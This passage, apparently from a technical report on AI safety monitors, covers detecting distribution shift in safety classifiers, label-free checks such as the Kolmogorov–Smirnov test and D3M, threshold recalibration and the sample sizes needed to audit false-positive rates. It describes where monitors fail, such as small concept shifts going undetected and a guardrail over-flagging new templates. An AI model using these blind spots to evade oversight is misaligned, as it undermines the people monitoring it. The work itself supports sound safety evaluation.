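Reweighting could not help with the concept shift because the requests had not changed. Fresh labels could help, but coverage fell to roughly half its original level. At 10% severity, no threshold met the target, so the gate stopped accepting predictions.

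The researchers also ran a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and checked for a shift at 40 points. Within 2,000 checks of the traffic, it detected a concept shift of 2.5% severity only 11.3% of the time. Random variation can easily hide a change this small. If 8% of predictions are normally wrong, a batch of 100 labels contains about eight errors, with a standard deviation of 2.7, so two or three more would be hard to distinguish from chance.

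These results come from classifiers that were much less accurate than a production safety monitor and worked on a task where unfamiliar requests were common. They support the general account of which correction suits each kind of shift, but the losses in coverage would not carry over to safety classifiers.

### Detecting a shift without labels

A two-sample test can tell a developer that scores have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the threshold at which the old and new samples differ most:

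D = max over t of |F_old(t) − F_new(t)|,

where F(t) is the share of scores at or below t. With 1,000 scores in each sample, D has to exceed about 0.061 to be significant at the 5% level.

This test is poorly suited to rare alarms. If the FPR rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and nothing else changes, D is only 0.009. Each sample would need about 46,000 scores for a difference that small to be significant. But if ordinary prompts get slightly longer and their scores shift from very low to low, the test can detect a change that affects no decisions.

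The experiment on model updates shows the second problem. It covered 156 combinations of an update, a dataset and a layer of the model. An update counted as damaging if it at least doubled the FPR at the old threshold or cut it by at least half. The largest rise in FPR for the chosen probes was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The table shows how well three label-free checks worked on stored harmless prompts.

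| Check | Damaging changes detected | Harmless changes passed |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| FPR estimated from the scores' mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of flagged prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected most damaging updates because these updates usually shifted the whole distribution of scores, not just its upper tail. It also raised an alarm for nearly half of the harmless updates.

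The second check assumes that harmless scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, which gives an FPR of 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and the FPR rises to about 9%. Harmful scores rise by the same amount, so AUROC doesn't change.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the FPR back to within a few percent of its target. This works well for a model update because the developer can run the same prompts before and after. If the traffic has changed too, the stored prompts are out of date, and both the check and the new threshold will be wrong.

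Another approach looks for signs that the classifier itself has become unreliable. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, describe a method called D3M. It trains a classifier whose last layer represents a range of plausible decision boundaries instead of a single one. For a batch of m texts, it draws K sets of predictions from that range and calculates how often each disagrees with the main classifier:

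φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1[ŷ_i^(k) ≠ ȳ_i],

where ȳ_i is the main prediction for text i and ŷ_i^(k) is the prediction in set k.

Before deployment, the developer calculates φ for many batches of familiar data. In deployment, D3M raises an alarm if φ for a new batch is at or above a high quantile of those values. All the plausible boundaries agree on texts whose classification the training data determine, so a larger share of such texts in traffic should not cause an alarm. The boundaries disagree mostly where training data are sparse, which is where errors are more likely.

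Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the shift and the labels, the method detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones. They tested it on medical records and images, not on safety classifiers. It cannot detect pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the texts do not, because φ does not use the true labels. It could also miss errors that all the plausible boundaries share, such as those caused by relying on a generator's style.

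### How many harmless samples an audit needs

To verify that an FPR is below 0.1%, a developer can fix the threshold, collect new harmless samples from the traffic, and count the false alarms. If the true FPR were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent samples would be 0.999ⁿ. The developer can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence once

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

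Every false alarm increases the number of samples required. Priye and colleagues use the general form of this test, which passes a classifier with E errors if the probability of E or fewer errors at the maximum permitted rate is at most 5%. For an FPR limit of 0.1%, the approximate sample sizes are:

| False alarms observed | Harmless samples required |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,290 |
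| 3 | 7,750 |

The developer has to choose the sample size in advance, because starting with 2,995 samples and adding more after each false alarm would give a bad monitor several chances to pass.

The smallest audit, which allows no false alarms in 2,995 samples, would also pass a monitor with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the limit, only 22% of the time. An audit of about 19,400 samples that allows up to 12 false alarms would pass the same monitor about 82% of the time. The closer the true rate is to the limit, the larger the audit has to be. For an error limit of 10%, Priye and colleagues calculated that each of 50 groups would need 450 samples if the true error rate were 5%, and 13,407 if it were 9%.

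Checking groups such as chemists and security researchers separately takes more data. The developer can keep the overall chance of wrongly passing any of 20 groups at 5% by allowing a 0.25% chance for each group. Each group then needs at least 5,989 samples without a false alarm, or about 120,000 in total.

More general guarantees are far less efficient. A bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) allows the developer to set the threshold and obtain a guarantee from the same m harmless samples. With a target rate of q and a failure probability of δ, the FPR is at most

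q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2m)).

With 3,000 samples and δ = 5%, the added margin is 2.5 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.8 million samples. The bound is loose because it holds for every threshold at once, so a developer with limited data should set the threshold on one sample and audit it on another.

To estimate a monitor's FPR, a developer can run it on a random sample of traffic and read only the conversations it flags. At a base rate of 0.04%, only about eight conversations in a sample of 19,400 are harmful, so counting every unflagged conversation as harmless barely changes the total number of harmless ones. A monitor with an FPR of 0.05% and a recall of 90% would flag about 17 conversations, which an annotator could read in an afternoon.

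Recall takes much more work to verify, because the missed harms are among the unflagged conversations. At the same base rate and recall, only about one unflagged conversation in 25,000 is a missed harm.

These calculations assume that the samples are independent and come from the traffic the monitor will screen. If one application sends thousands of nearly identical prompts, 3,000 samples may contain only a few hundred different cases. New kinds of traffic are a bigger problem. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail for AI agents with a threshold that flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two models. Zero flags in 192 samples rules out an FPR above about 1.5%. On harmless replies to requests with new templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.81% for one model and 35.94% for the other.
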